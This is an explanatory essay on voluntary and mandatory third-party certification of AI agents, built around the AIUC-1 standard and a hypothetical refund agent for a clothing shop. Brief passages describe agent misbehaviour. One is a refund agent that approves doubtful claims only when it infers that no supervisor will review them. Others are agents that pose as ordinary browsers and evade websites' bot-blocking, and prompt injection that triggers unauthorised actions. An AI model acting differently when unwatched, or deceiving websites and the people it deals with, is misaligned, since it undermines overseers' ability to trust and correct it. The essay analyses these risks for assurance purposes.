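# Voluntary and mandatory safety standards for AI agents: the case for third-party certification

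## What it means to certify an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, for example to send messages, run code or make payments. Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets a standard, which is a published set of requirements. It usually lasts for a fixed period. Certification is long established in fields such as food handling and electrical goods, but it is new for AI agents. AIUC-1, a commercial standard for agents, dates from 2025. Companies and governments have not settled whether certification of agents should stay optional, bring legal benefits or become compulsory.

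There is also no consensus definition of an agent, as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) emphasizes planning, adapting and acting "with little to no human oversight". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues real products, uses a stricter definition. It includes a system only if it can work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation and handle loosely worded instructions. It also excludes products built for a single field. A certifier could hardly exclude such products, since a company may well buy an agent for one job.

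### An agent that gives refunds

Suppose an online clothing shop buys a customer-service agent that can read customers' accounts and issue refunds. A customer writes that a coat arrived torn. The agent looks up the order, checks the delivery date against the returns policy, refunds $80 and sends the customer a confirmation.

Several layers produce that behaviour. The bottom layer is the base model, a large language model from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). It generates the plan and each request to use a tool. The next layer is the instructions, written in ordinary language, which cover the returns policy, the tone to take and when to hand over to a person. The agent acts through software tools, in this case an account look-up, a refund function and a messaging service. Permissions limit what those tools may do. The look-up can read an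 account but cannot alter it, and the refund function can pay up to $100, with larger refunds needing an employee's approval. Many agents also have a memory of earlier conversations.

A $100 spending limit could be written into an agent's instructions or set as a permission in the payment software. The model usually follows its instructions but sometimes does not, while the payment software enforces the limit whatever the model generates. IMDA's May 2026 revision gives such controls more prominence by counting access controls, human approvals and logging among an agent's core components, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's briefing, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

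Several companies share control of all this. The developer trains the model. The vendor builds the agent around it and sells it. The deployer, here the shop, adds its own policy, connects its own accounts and sets the limits. Staufer and colleagues studied 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. They call an agent that a business builds on another company's platform "a joint product", because the platform company cannot foresee every use and the business customer cannot inspect the model. Only four of the 30 agents came with a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. They warn that buyers and regulators who rely only on the model's documentation risk false assurance.

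### Alignment and safety

Alignment is the degree to which a system does what its developer, operator and users legitimately intend, including when nobody is checking. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm to users and others, whatever the cause. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead treats alignment as the work of making AI meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and adds that this work currently tends to emphasise behaviour. That emphasis helps assessors, who can observe behaviour much more easily than goals.

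The word "legitimately" matters because intentions conflict. The customer with the torn coat wants a refund, another customer whose coat is fine wants one too, and the shop wants to pay as little as possible. If the shop instructed the agent to tell customers falsely that they had no legal right to a refund, an agent that complied would be obedient but not aligned. Whoever writes a standard has to decide whose intentions count and on which matters.

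An agent can be aligned and still be unsafe. Suppose the shop's database has merged the records of two customers with the same name. The agent follows the policy exactly and pays the right amount, but it sends a confirmation containing a home address to a stranger. The agent has acted as the developer, the shop and the customer wanted, and the shop still has a data breach.

An AI agent can also be safe and misaligned. For example, training might have taught a refund agent to approve doubtful claims, because approval ends conversations quickly and earns good ratings, but only when its inputs suggest that no supervisor will review the case. If it can refund at most $5 per claim, with a small daily total, the losses are trivial and nobody is harmed. The agent is safe only because of its permissions. If the limit rises to $5,000, the same agent becomes dangerous with no change to its instructions.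 An assessor who certified it as safe under the first limit would have learned almost nothing about its safety under the second.

Failures in practice can be hard to classify this way. IMDA lists erroneous actions, such as booking an appointment for the wrong date, separately from unauthorised ones, such as skipping a human approval that company policy requires. Unauthorised actions look more like misalignment than erroneous ones do, but they are security failures when an attacker causes them by hiding commands in text that the agent reads, a technique known as prompt injection.

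### Who checks, and who vouches

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets stated requirements. In slides on secure software, the US standards agency NIST breaks it into four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and "what about assurances next week?"

A standard for a shop's refund agent might allow one wrong payment in a thousand and no disclosure of one customer's account to another. Evaluation and audit are ways to check whether the agent meets that standard. An evaluation tests how a model or agent behaves. For example, an assessor might send the agent 5,000 invented complaints, some of them attempts at fraud, and count the wrong payments. An audit is a structured examination of evidence against stated criteria, ending in a report. The evidence may include evaluation results, payment logs, access settings and the record of how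 the shop dealt with earlier mistakes. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for the field, the criteria must exist before the audit begins. An evaluation can be done without criteria, but then nobody can tell whether the result is good enough.

The third question concerns attestation, ISO/IEC's term for issuing a statement that something meets the requirements. The statement is a declaration if the supplier issues it and certification if a third party does. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), points out that any certificate therefore requires an independent evaluation. ISO/IEC specifies that neither kind of statement is by itself a contractual or legal guarantee, which a buyer could easily miss.

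Assurance about an agent's future behaviour depends on surveillance, meaning repeated checks while a certificate is valid. Surveillance matters more for an agent than for a product such as a kettle, because the developer may update the agent's base model between audits. ISO/IEC also distinguishes verification, which confirms claims about past events, from validation, which confirms that a claim about future use is plausible. An assessor can use payment logs to verify that a shop's agent handled 99 per cent of last quarter's refunds correctly. The shop mostly cares about next quarter, for which the assessor can confirm only that a claim is plausible.

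ISO/IEC classifies checking by who does it. First-party checking is done by the supplier, second-party checking by someone with a user's interest, such as the purchaser, and third-party checking by a body independent of the supplier and without a user's interest. For a shop that buys an AI agent, these would be the vendor, the shop and an outside laboratory. A consultant who works on the vendor's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party, even if the consultant is a separate company. ISO/IEC includes regulators who enforce consumer-protection rules among its examples of second parties, because they act on behalf of users.

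The labels also depend on what is being assessed. The vendor is a second party when it tests the base model it rents, because it is a purchaser, and the first party when it tests its own agent. Once the shop adds its own policy and limits, it becomes a supplier of sorts to its customers, so its test starts to look less like a buyer's check and more like self-assessment.

NIST notes that third parties have no interest in the sale but do have a financial interest in the assessment. ISO/IEC accordingly defines independence (freedom from another's control) separately from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). Accreditation is meant to protect both, along with competence. *Conformity assessment approaches*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), defines accreditation as a third party's attestation that an assessor is competent to carry out specific tasks. The British certifier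 BSI, for instance, advertises in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that three national accreditors have approved it to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. For AIUC-1, the company that wrote the standard accredits the auditors itself. ISO/IEC's vocabulary permits this because an accreditor's authority may come from government, contracts, market acceptance or the owner of a scheme, but these sources of authority do not justify equal trust.

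### What the certificate is about

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, allows for certifying an organisation, its personnel, its systems or its products. For AI agents, the most important things to certify are the company's management process, the particular agent and the general-purpose model.

A certificate for a management process, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, shows that a company assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them, records its decisions and responds to problems. Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hold one, but that it does not guarantee that ChatGPT will answer accurately or that nobody can misuse Claude. The refund agent's vendor could hold the same certificate while its agent paid the wrong people, since the certificate would show the shop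 only that the vendor had made someone responsible for noticing such errors.

Certifying a particular agent, as AIUC-1 does, is closer to what the shop wants to know, but only if the certificate covers the agent the shop runs. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the auditor examined the vendor's standard version, with a $100 ceiling and no access to home addresses, the result is a poor guide to the agent in a shop that has changed both. Because the agent is a joint product, the vendor can present its own half for assessment, but the shop's half may not exist yet.

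Assessing general-purpose models has the widest reach. Nearly all prominent agents are built on three model families, so a few thorough assessments would be relevant to thousands of products. Model assessments are also the natural place to look for dangers that don't depend on the agent's job, such as skill at hacking. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that the concentration on three families could make evaluation simpler, but they doubt that anyone can construct valid tests of agents at the model level, because the risk depends on the agent's tools and autonomy. For example, testing the base model would not show that a shop had failed to limit the refunds its agent can issue.

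The three objects address different questions, and a buyer may need all of them. It is hard to tell which company should be held responsible for a given failure. In 2024, the working group found that the field had no well-developed account of who is responsible for which layer, or of whom an auditor should ask to confirm a claim.

### From promise to legal duty

How much pressure a company is under to obtain a certificate is a matter of degree. Five steps cover most of the range.

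1. A public promise. The vendor publishes a safety policy and no outsider checks it. Half of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied could point to a safety framework of some kind.
2. A voluntary certificate. The vendor pays an assessor because it hopes to win business or improve its product. A rival without a certificate remains free to sell.
3. A certificate that customers or insurers demand. No law applies, but the shop will not sign, or the insurer will not cover the agent, without one. If every likely buyer asks, a small vendor may barely notice the difference from a legal duty.
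4. A certificate that the law rewards. The vendor may still decline, but those who meet the standard get something for it, such as a safe harbour, a rule that gives them legal protection. EU law offers a relative of this, a presumption of compliance for companies that follow an officially recognised standard, although there, as CEPA describes it, the reward comes from following the standard and not from holding a certificate.
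5. An audit or licence that the law requires. An audit duty can leave the company free to sell while the auditors work. A licence keeps the product off the market until someone approves it.

NTIA thought it impractical to require certification of every AI system because so many products will contain one. It reported that some commentators strongly supported licensing high-risk general-purpose models, while others feared that licences would shield established companies from newcomers. OpenAI was among those in favour of licences for the most capable future models.

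The steps rank schemes by how much pressure they put on vendors, not by how thoroughly anyone examines the agent. Debates about "voluntary" against "third-party" schemes tend to confuse the two. A legislature could require every vendor of refund agents to test its own product and sign a declaration, which would be compulsory but entirely first-party. A vendor under no obligation could hire an outside team to attack its agent every three months and publish the results. The shop would learn far more from the second scheme, but nothing about the vendors who chose not to take part.

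Mixed arrangements are also possible, in which one party tests the product and another vouches that it meets the standard. ANSI notes that some US regulations require third-party testing to support a supplier's own declaration of conformity.

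## Why buyers of AI agents want independent certificates

The argument for independent certificates is based on the problems buyers face. An online shop that wants a refund agent has to choose between vendors whose products look much the same in a demonstration. Each vendor knows more about its own agent than the shop can find out, and other shops considering the same agent have to repeat the same checks. Once the agent is running, it handles cases faster than the shop's staff can monitor them.

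### What vendors disclose

A vendor has usually seen its agent fail. It has logs from earlier customers, results from internal tests and a list of faults it hasn't fixed yet. A buyer sees only what the vendor chooses to publish. Staufer and colleagues measured how much vendors disclose by selecting 30 agents from 95 candidates and recording 45 facts about each, including its price and emergency stop. They used public information and corrections from the companies, and ran no tests of their own. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries but sent substantive comments on only four of the agents.

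Eight of the 45 facts concern safety, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the resulting 240 entries across the 30 agents. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. The only agents with safety documents of their own were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also train the underlying model. A buyer choosing any other vendor in the sample would have found no such document.

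Agents sold to businesses had the largest gaps, with 66 per cent of their safety entries blank, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building business agents, reports that an outside firm tested its system by trying to break into it, but does not publish the method or results.

A vendor with a blank entry may still have tested its agent, and may show the reports privately to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, though a large bank can insist on that more easily than a clothing shop can. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), the first edition of the same project, also found ample information about what agents can do and little about their safety. Disclosure about the underlying models has worsened. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades model developers on openness, fell from 58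 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*.

When vendors of good agents publish their test results, buyers can draw conclusions about the vendors that don't, but only if they can believe the published results. A vendor that chose its own test cases can publish a flattering number without lying, and buyers can't tell that number from one produced by a fair test.

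### Checking before purchase and watching afterwards

The shop could investigate for itself, but most companies are poorly equipped to. In a poll of about 850 business leaders in eight countries, published in BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025), only 35 per cent said their organisation had a standard way to assess whether an AI tool was working as intended. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives this as a main reason to use outside assessors, who can provide skills that firms may lack in-house. The legal work is expensive too, and buyers who each do it alone duplicate the expense. Practitioners told a forum of UK regulators that interpreting guidance, negotiating positions and drafting contracts took a "formidable investment", according to DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation*.

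Checking the agent after purchase is harder still. Suppose the shop receives 2,000 refund claims a day and an employee needs five minutes to review one. Reviewing them all would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 full-time staff, who could have handled the claims without the agent. If the shop instead reviews a random 20 claims a day, and the agent gets one claim in a thousand wrong, staff will find an error about once every 50 days, and the agent will make about 100 errors in that time.

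Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, writes in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents already negotiate and transact faster than a person could supervise in real time. Product design can make supervision harder. Staufer and colleagues found that two of the five browser agents in their sample gave users no easy way to step in before the task was finished. Six business platforms could run agents in response to an event, such as an incoming email, with nobody involved in the task. Twelve of the 30 agents either gave users no way to monitor usage or only notified them when they reached a limit.

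A certificate can't replace monitoring, but it moves some of the checking to a point before the agent has touched any real money.

### How ignorance can empty a market

In *The Market for "Lemons"*, Akerlof (1970) used second-hand cars to show that a market can shrink or even disappear when sellers know more than buyers about what is being sold. A lemon is a car that turns out to be bad. The same argument applies to refund agents, as an example with a few invented numbers can illustrate.

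Suppose that the quality of the agents for sale, *q*, is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows the quality of its own agent and will accept any price of at least *q* thousand dollars. An agent is worth 1.5*q* thousand dollars to a shop, so every sale could leave both sides better off. But the shop knows only how quality is spread, not the quality of any particular agent.

The shop might start by offering 75, which is what an average agent is worth to it (1.5 × 50). Vendors whose agents are above 75 withdraw. The remaining agents average 37.5, so one of them is worth only about 56 to the shop. If the shop cuts its offer to 56, more vendors leave and the average drops again. No price stops the slide:

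- At a price *p* of up to 100, only agents with *q* below *p* are on offer.
- Their average quality is *p*/2.
- An average agent is therefore worth 1.5 × *p*/2 = 0.75*p* to the shop, which is less than the price.

At prices above 100, vendors offer every agent, but the average one is still worth only 75 to a shop. Nothing sells, even though every agent is worth 50% more to a shop than to its vendor. Akerlof reached the same result with quality ranging from 0 to 2.

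We can add a certificate to Akerlof's model, which did not include one. Suppose an assessor certifies all agents with a *q* of at least 60 and no others. Certified agents average 80, so each is worth 120 to a shop that knows only that it passed. The vendor of the best agent will accept 100, so any price between 100 and 120 keeps all the certified agents on sale. Agents below 60 remain unsold, because the slide continues among them. The certificate covers 40 per cent of the agents but recovers 64 per cent of the gains that full information would bring, because better agents produce larger gains.

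Now suppose the assessor also mistakenly passes a share *e* of the agents below 60, however bad they are. The table shows what happens to a market of 100 agents if every vendor with a certificate offers its agent for sale.

| Share *e* of substandard agents that pass | Certified agents | Average quality | Value to a shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| 0.1 | 46 | 73.5 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 52 | 68.5 | 103 |
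| 0.3 | 58 | 64.5 | 97 |

The best vendors stay only while a certified agent is worth at least 100 to a shop:

(4,800 + 2,700*e*) / (40 + 60*e*) ≥ 100

This holds while *e* is no more than 8/33, or about 0.24. Slightly above that, the best agents leave the market, and above 0.25 no certified agent sells at any price. At 0.25, about 15 of every 55 certificates are false, so a certificate can lose all its commercial value even when nearly three-quarters of the agents that carry it deserve it. The assessor's fee must come out of the same margin. A perfect certificate leaves room for a fee of up to 20 per agent, but at *e* = 0.2 the margin is less than 3.

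NTIA made a version of this argument, without a formal model, in March 2024, more than a year before AIUC-1 appeared. It wrote that voluntary certification could help people navigate the AI market and encourage vendors to compete on trustworthiness, provided the certification was "sufficiently rigorous and independent". In the model, this condition means keeping *e* low.

The exact thresholds depend on the assumptions that shops care only about average value, have enough money to buy, and learn nothing from trials or a vendor's reputation. They also depend on quality being a single number that is the same for every shop, on the assessor never failing a good agent, and on false passes falling evenly across the bad agents. That last assumption matters a good deal. If only near misses received false passes, the good agents would all stay on sale until *e* reached 0.44. But the vendor of the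 worst agent gains most from a false pass, so it has the strongest reason to seek one.

Software also differs from second-hand cars in that a vendor can supply another copy of an agent for very little, so a good agent may stay on sale at a low price. The more likely harm is that vendors stop spending money on quality that buyers can't see. Akerlof's explanation still applies, because the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group, and hardly any of it goes to the vendor that paid for that quality.

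The collapse also requires that the vendor knows how good its agent is. Akerlof showed that trade goes ahead if vendor and shop are equally ignorant, because the vendor accepts 50 for an agent of unknown quality and the shop will pay up to 75. A vendor that rents its base model may not know how the agent behaves in rare situations. An assessment is still worth having in that case because it can find faults, but the lemons argument gives no further reason to want one.

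Besides certificates, remedies include the guarantees, brand names and licences that Akerlof lists. The refund agent's vendor could promise to repay every wrong refund, which would put the risk on the party that knows most about the agent. But a start-up can repay only as much money as it has, and it has no well-known brand to protect, so certificates are most useful to new vendors. Akerlof also warned that institutions that provide such remedies tend to be large and can become powerful, which is a reason to watch whoever runs the dominant standard for agents.

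### How far distrust holds buyers back

The market for AI agents has not collapsed. Mousicos (2026), in *Companies Are Investing in AI, Despite Trusting It Less*, reports that companies are still spending heavily despite their doubts. Most businesses that avoid AI also don't give distrust as the reason. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* draws on interviews with 3,500 UK businesses between February and May 2025. Asked what had kept them from adopting AI, 71 per cent said they had found no use for it, 60 per cent said they lacked the skills, and 28 per cent cited unclear regulation. Most businesses said their concerns about trust had not prevented or delayed deployment.

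This is fairly strong evidence that certificates would not greatly increase purchases, though it concerns AI in general. Only 7 per cent of the AI users in the survey had adopted agents, and the published list of barriers does not include a lack of assurance. Businesses did say that clearer industry standards would help.

Companies' distrust is clearer in what they allow their agents to do. According to PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), every wholesale firm surveyed, 90 per cent of retailers and 85 per cent of construction firms limited their agents to looking things up. Paying a refund, for example, would go beyond that limit. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers. More than half said that their AI could act on its own, and 87 per cent saw a gap in how their organisations approve and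 control it.

Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports survey results from organisations with autonomous agents. The share that let some agents alter live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July 2026 to 56 per cent in August. The size of the drop deserves little weight, because the August survey had only 140 respondents and both samples were self-selected readers and panel members of one technology publication. A more useful result is that 61 per cent of the organisations that test before release had seen at least one AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that reached customers in the past year. That gives buyers a reason to want better checks than their own, although an outside assessor has to rely on tests too.

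There is less direct evidence of demand for certificates. In BSI's poll, 54 per cent of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them, and 67 per cent said the same about greater openness over the data the tools use. But BSI sells external validation, and respondents could agree without committing to anything. Requests from people with money at stake are stronger evidence. *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, an article by the British technology trade body techUK, says that investors now require assurance evidence, insurers factor it into coverage and procurement teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts.

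Together, the surveys suggest that a lack of assurance limits agents' authority more than it discourages companies from buying them. The main effect of a trusted certificate would probably be to persuade companies to let their agents do more. For example, a shop might raise its agent's refund limit from $20 to $100.

### What one common standard adds

Without a common standard, each shop could still get independent checks by hiring its own laboratory. But if 200 shops each considered the same ten agents and paid $20,000 per check, they would spend $40 million on 2,000 checks, most of them near-duplicates. For a quarter of that sum, they could fund one $1 million assessment of each agent, with fifty times the budget of a private check. No shop would fund these assessments alone, because the other 199 would benefit for free. The real saving would be smaller, since each shop must still check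 its own settings and data.

A common standard also makes results comparable. One vendor may advertise that its agent decides 99 per cent of claims correctly, and another that its agent blocks 97 per cent of attacks. Even if both figures are true, they don't help a buyer choose between the agents, because they measure different things. The buyer could rank the agents if both were tested on the same claims and the same attacks, with the same definition of a failure. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the lawyer John Bautista as saying that companies need "one clear standard" because new laws and frameworks keep appearing. Bautista helped to create one such standard, AIUC-1, so he has an interest in which one companies adopt.

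Pooled records of failures may be the largest benefit. Suppose an agent discloses a customer's address once in every 100,000 conversations. A shop with 2,000 conversations a month would expect to see this about once in four years and might dismiss it as a one-off. Five hundred such shops would see ten cases a month, enough to find the cause. Someone has to collect the reports, and a common standard can define what counts as a failure and require certificate holders to report it. Insurers also have a reason to track failures. Rune Kvist, who runs AIUC, told Goldman that his company would track where agents go wrong, and that insurers can often require particular precautions. But claims records leave out any failure for which nobody files a claim.

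In the World Economic Forum article, Shikiar argues for open standards on the grounds that proprietary fixes leave gaps where different companies' systems meet. The article's cautionary example is the US payment card industry, which adopted the chip cards that other countries already used only after losses from card fraud had passed $16 billion by 2014. Shikiar is writing about identity and permission, which are easier to standardise than alignment. A cryptographic record can prove that the shop authorised its agent to pay up to $100, but not that the coat was torn.

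Standardising too early also has drawbacks. DSIT expects certificates for assessors' methods to make services more consistent and give customers a clearer idea of what they are buying, but warns that they could imply a consensus that doesn't exist and make it harder to change methods as practice improves. Separate private checks, even amateurish ones, would fail in different ways, but if every assessor uses the same tests, every buyer is exposed to whatever those tests miss.

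### Protecting buyers and protecting everyone else

As the buyer, the shop will pay for evidence that its agent doesn't give money away, leak its data or insult its customers. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that the agent never refuses a valid claim, because a wrongly refused refund saves it $80 unless the customer complains or leaves. Certifiers who design their tests around what shops want could check thoroughly for overpayment but barely for underpayment.

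Some harms fall on people who aren't customers of anyone involved. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, so their traffic resembled a person's. The company behind one agent, Browser Use, advertised the agent's ability to get past websites' bot-blocking systems. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with an AI. Buyers may value some of these features, since an agent that gets past a website's defences finishes more tasks. In such cases, competition for buyers pushes vendors to act against what the website's owner would want.

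The lemons model can also include harm to outsiders. An agent of quality 80 is worth 120 to the shop and 80 to its vendor, so a sale creates a joint gain of 40. If the agent also causes 50 of harm to other people, the sale produces a net loss of 10. Without a certificate, the sale would not have happened. A certificate that accurately measures quality to the buyer can therefore increase total harm by making such sales possible.

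Akerlof also wrote that private and social returns differ in these markets, because an honest seller's good products benefit other sellers, and that government action might sometimes help. But solving that problem completely would not reduce the harm to outsiders.

Buyers share outsiders' interest in preventing harm when somebody can make the buyers pay for it. If the law holds a shop liable for leaking a customer's address, the shop bears the customer's loss and will want a certificate that covers such leaks. Reputation has a similar effect when a harm becomes public and people can trace it to the shop. Neither liability nor reputation works well when the harm is spread thinly over many strangers, or when it is larger than the buyer could ever pay. If an attacker turned a small retailer's agent against a hospital's computers, the retailer could lose at most the value of its business, so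 it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the attack.

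## The case for voluntary certification

Even without a law requiring certification, a shop can refuse to buy a refund agent until the vendor produces a certificate, and an insurer can charge more for an agent that lacks one. Supporters of voluntary certification expect this pressure from buyers and insurers to do more good than a legal duty written before anyone knows which tests work.

Many advocates of voluntary certification write standards, perform audits or hold certificates, and they do not necessarily oppose regulation. AIUC, the start-up behind AIUC-1, set out its position in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a July 2026 submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities. The company disclosed its commercial interest in outside assurance and recommended independent review of high-risk AI at banks,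 but advised against prescribing any particular certificate.

### Why supporters would keep it optional

The main argument for voluntary certification is that it can adapt quickly. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, which the audit firm Sensiba says lets it keep up with new capabilities, research and incidents. Legislatures rarely revise technical statutes that often, and ISO normally reviews its international standards only every five years.

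If a legislature had written tests for customer-service AI in early 2023, when most such systems could only answer questions, it would probably have required checks for offensive or false text. An AI agent that issues refunds could pass all of those checks and still pay the wrong person, because it pays through a software tool and the checks only cover what it writes. Vendors would still have spent their testing budgets on the required tests, and those that had built compliance departments around them would have had a reason to resist better ones.

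Frequent revision also means that two certificates issued six months apart may be based on different versions of a standard, so a buyer has to ask which one the auditor used. Revising a standard often does not guarantee that it is current, either. The July 2026 release of AIUC-1 still offers NIST's 2023 classification of attacks as its example for vendors to follow, although AIUC cites the 2025 edition elsewhere in the same submission. More importantly, a law could require a current certificate and leave the tests to whoever maintains the standard. Speed is therefore a much stronger argument against writing tests into statutes than against making certification compulsory.

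Supporters also point out that a voluntary scheme lets small firms delay certification. If a start-up earned $60,000 a year from its refund agent, it would probably leave the market if the law made it pay $40,000 for an audit and a year of tests. Under a voluntary scheme, it could sell to small shops first and seek a certificate when a large retailer asked for one. This works well if a small vendor can do only a little damage, but an agent's power depends on its model, tools and permissions, and a three-person company can rent the same base model as a bank. Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, repeats the example of a $20 coding agent that causes $200 million of damage.

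The pressure to get certified is supposed to come from buyers and insurers, who have money at stake. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) reports that large buyers increasingly ask about AI governance when they evaluate vendors. Joe Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC authorised to audit against its standard. Neely expects insurers to be stricter than buyers, because they set prices and exclusions according to how much they trust an agent, and writes that "an uninsurable agent is an undeployable one." This overstates the present situation, since nothing stops a company from running an agent without insurance, but it does describe what has happened in some older industries.

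### Three standards that became hard to refuse

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began in Chicago in 1894, when the electrical inspector William Merrill set up a laboratory with insurers' support. Electric wiring was new and caused fires, and the insurers paid for the damage. UL tested products, wrote standards for them and let manufacturers that passed use its mark. No general law obliged manufacturers to apply, but insurers, building inspectors and retailers began to look for the mark, and a lamp without it became hard to sell. US workplace-safety rules now require many kinds of electrical equipment to be approved by a recognised laboratory, such as UL.

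A SOC 2 report covers a company that handles other companies' data, such as a payroll or cloud-storage provider. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) introduced it in the early 2010s. An accountant examines the provider's security controls and, if the provider chooses, its controls over matters such as confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. AICPA links demand for these reports to outsourcing and the wider use of technology. A bank with 500 suppliers can't inspect each one, so its purchasing department asks for a SOC 2 report. Software companies that want large customers therefore get one whether or not they think it improves their security.

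The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) spread through contracts. The major card companies issued it in 2004 for businesses that store or process card details. A shop that wants to take cards must agree to comply. If it doesn't comply, the card companies can fine the bank that handles its payments, and the bank can pass on the fine or stop serving the shop. The largest merchants need an outside assessment or its equivalent every year, while most small ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. Although the standard was private, it was never really optional for shops, and Nevada wrote compliance into state law in 2009.

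In *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, Limebear cites SOC 2 and PCI DSS to argue that independent standards allowed businesses to adopt new technology "without extensive one-off vetting". Limebear writes for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds an AIUC-1 certificate, but the comparison is reasonable within limits.

In each case, someone controlled access to something companies needed: insurance and shelf space for UL, large contracts for SOC 2, and the card networks for PCI DSS. AI agents also have large buyers, who could require certification in their contracts as they do with SOC 2. Insurers have only begun to cover agents, and there is no counterpart to the card networks. The developers of the three main model families could come closest if they refused to let companies build high-risk agents on their models without a certificate.

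The precedents also concern simpler products. A laboratory can overheat a lamp until it fails, and the next lamp off the production line will behave in much the same way, but an agent may behave differently after a model update. And wide adoption of a standard is not evidence that it prevents harm.

### How AIUC-1 works

According to KPMG, AIUC developed its standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry body) and MITRE (a non-profit research organisation). When Schellman became an auditor, it reported that an advisory consortium included more than 60 security leaders. The consortium has since grown to more than 250. Its members include JP Morgan, Salesforce and HubSpot, according to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author also belongs to it. Companies that sell agents therefore help to shape the rules alongside those that buy them.

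The release of July 15, 2026 has 51 active requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Have the agent attacked by outside testers at least quarterly |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent angry, biased or deceptive outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Block tool calls that exceed the agent's authority |
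| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves a change of base model |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent in cyberattacks |

The earlier release of the standard, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, makes outside testing of tool calls mandatory at least every three months. AIUC describes at least five requirements in the current release as optional. Among them are a quality-management system, a policy on transparency documents, and three forms of oversight, namely ongoing monitoring across risk categories, flagging of high-risk outputs for human review, and ways for users to step in. A vendor could therefore earn a certificate for an agent that users can't pause, even though buyers who can't watch every action might value a stop button more than most of the mandatory items.

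Each requirement is similarly divided into core controls, which a vendor should implement, and supplemental controls, which it may implement. For logging, the core controls include recording inputs, processing steps and outputs. Storing those records so that nobody can alter them unnoticed is supplemental.

To begin certification, the vendor and the auditor decide which agent to assess and which parts of the system to include. Sigman writes that organisations with several agents typically start with the riskiest. Next, the vendor gathers evidence, such as policies, system settings and contracts, and fixes any gaps. Sensiba adds that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, so a written policy alone is not enough.

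Testers then send the agent thousands of prompts designed to make it fail, for example by leaking data, inventing facts or misusing a tool. Any problems they find go back to the vendor to be fixed. Finally, the auditor compares all the evidence with the requirements and writes a report. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, that report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Sigman says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a company that sells a customer-service agent, gives a range of four to ten weeks.

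A certificate lasts 12 months, and the vendor must be reassessed to renew it. Fin notes that the certificate stays valid only if technical testing takes place at least every three months.

Outside firms do only part of the certification work. Schellman and Sensiba are accredited auditors, and BSI offers the audit of operational controls. Sensiba (2026) announced that it has been fully accredited since November 4, 2026. AIUC writes the standard, runs the recurring technical tests itself and issues the certificates, which creates obvious conflicts of interest.

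### A certificate for the refund agent

AIUC's own example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The control objective is for the agent to use only approved tools and stay within the authority and transaction limits for its task. For the clothing shop's agent, an auditor would first look for settings that restrict it to the account look-up, the refund function and the messaging service. The auditor would then check that the payment software enforces the $100 limit and that the logs record every tool call.

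The shop also requires an employee to approve any refund above $100. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control in AIUC-1, so the vendor can leave it out of the assessment. The shop should check that the audit covered the approval step.

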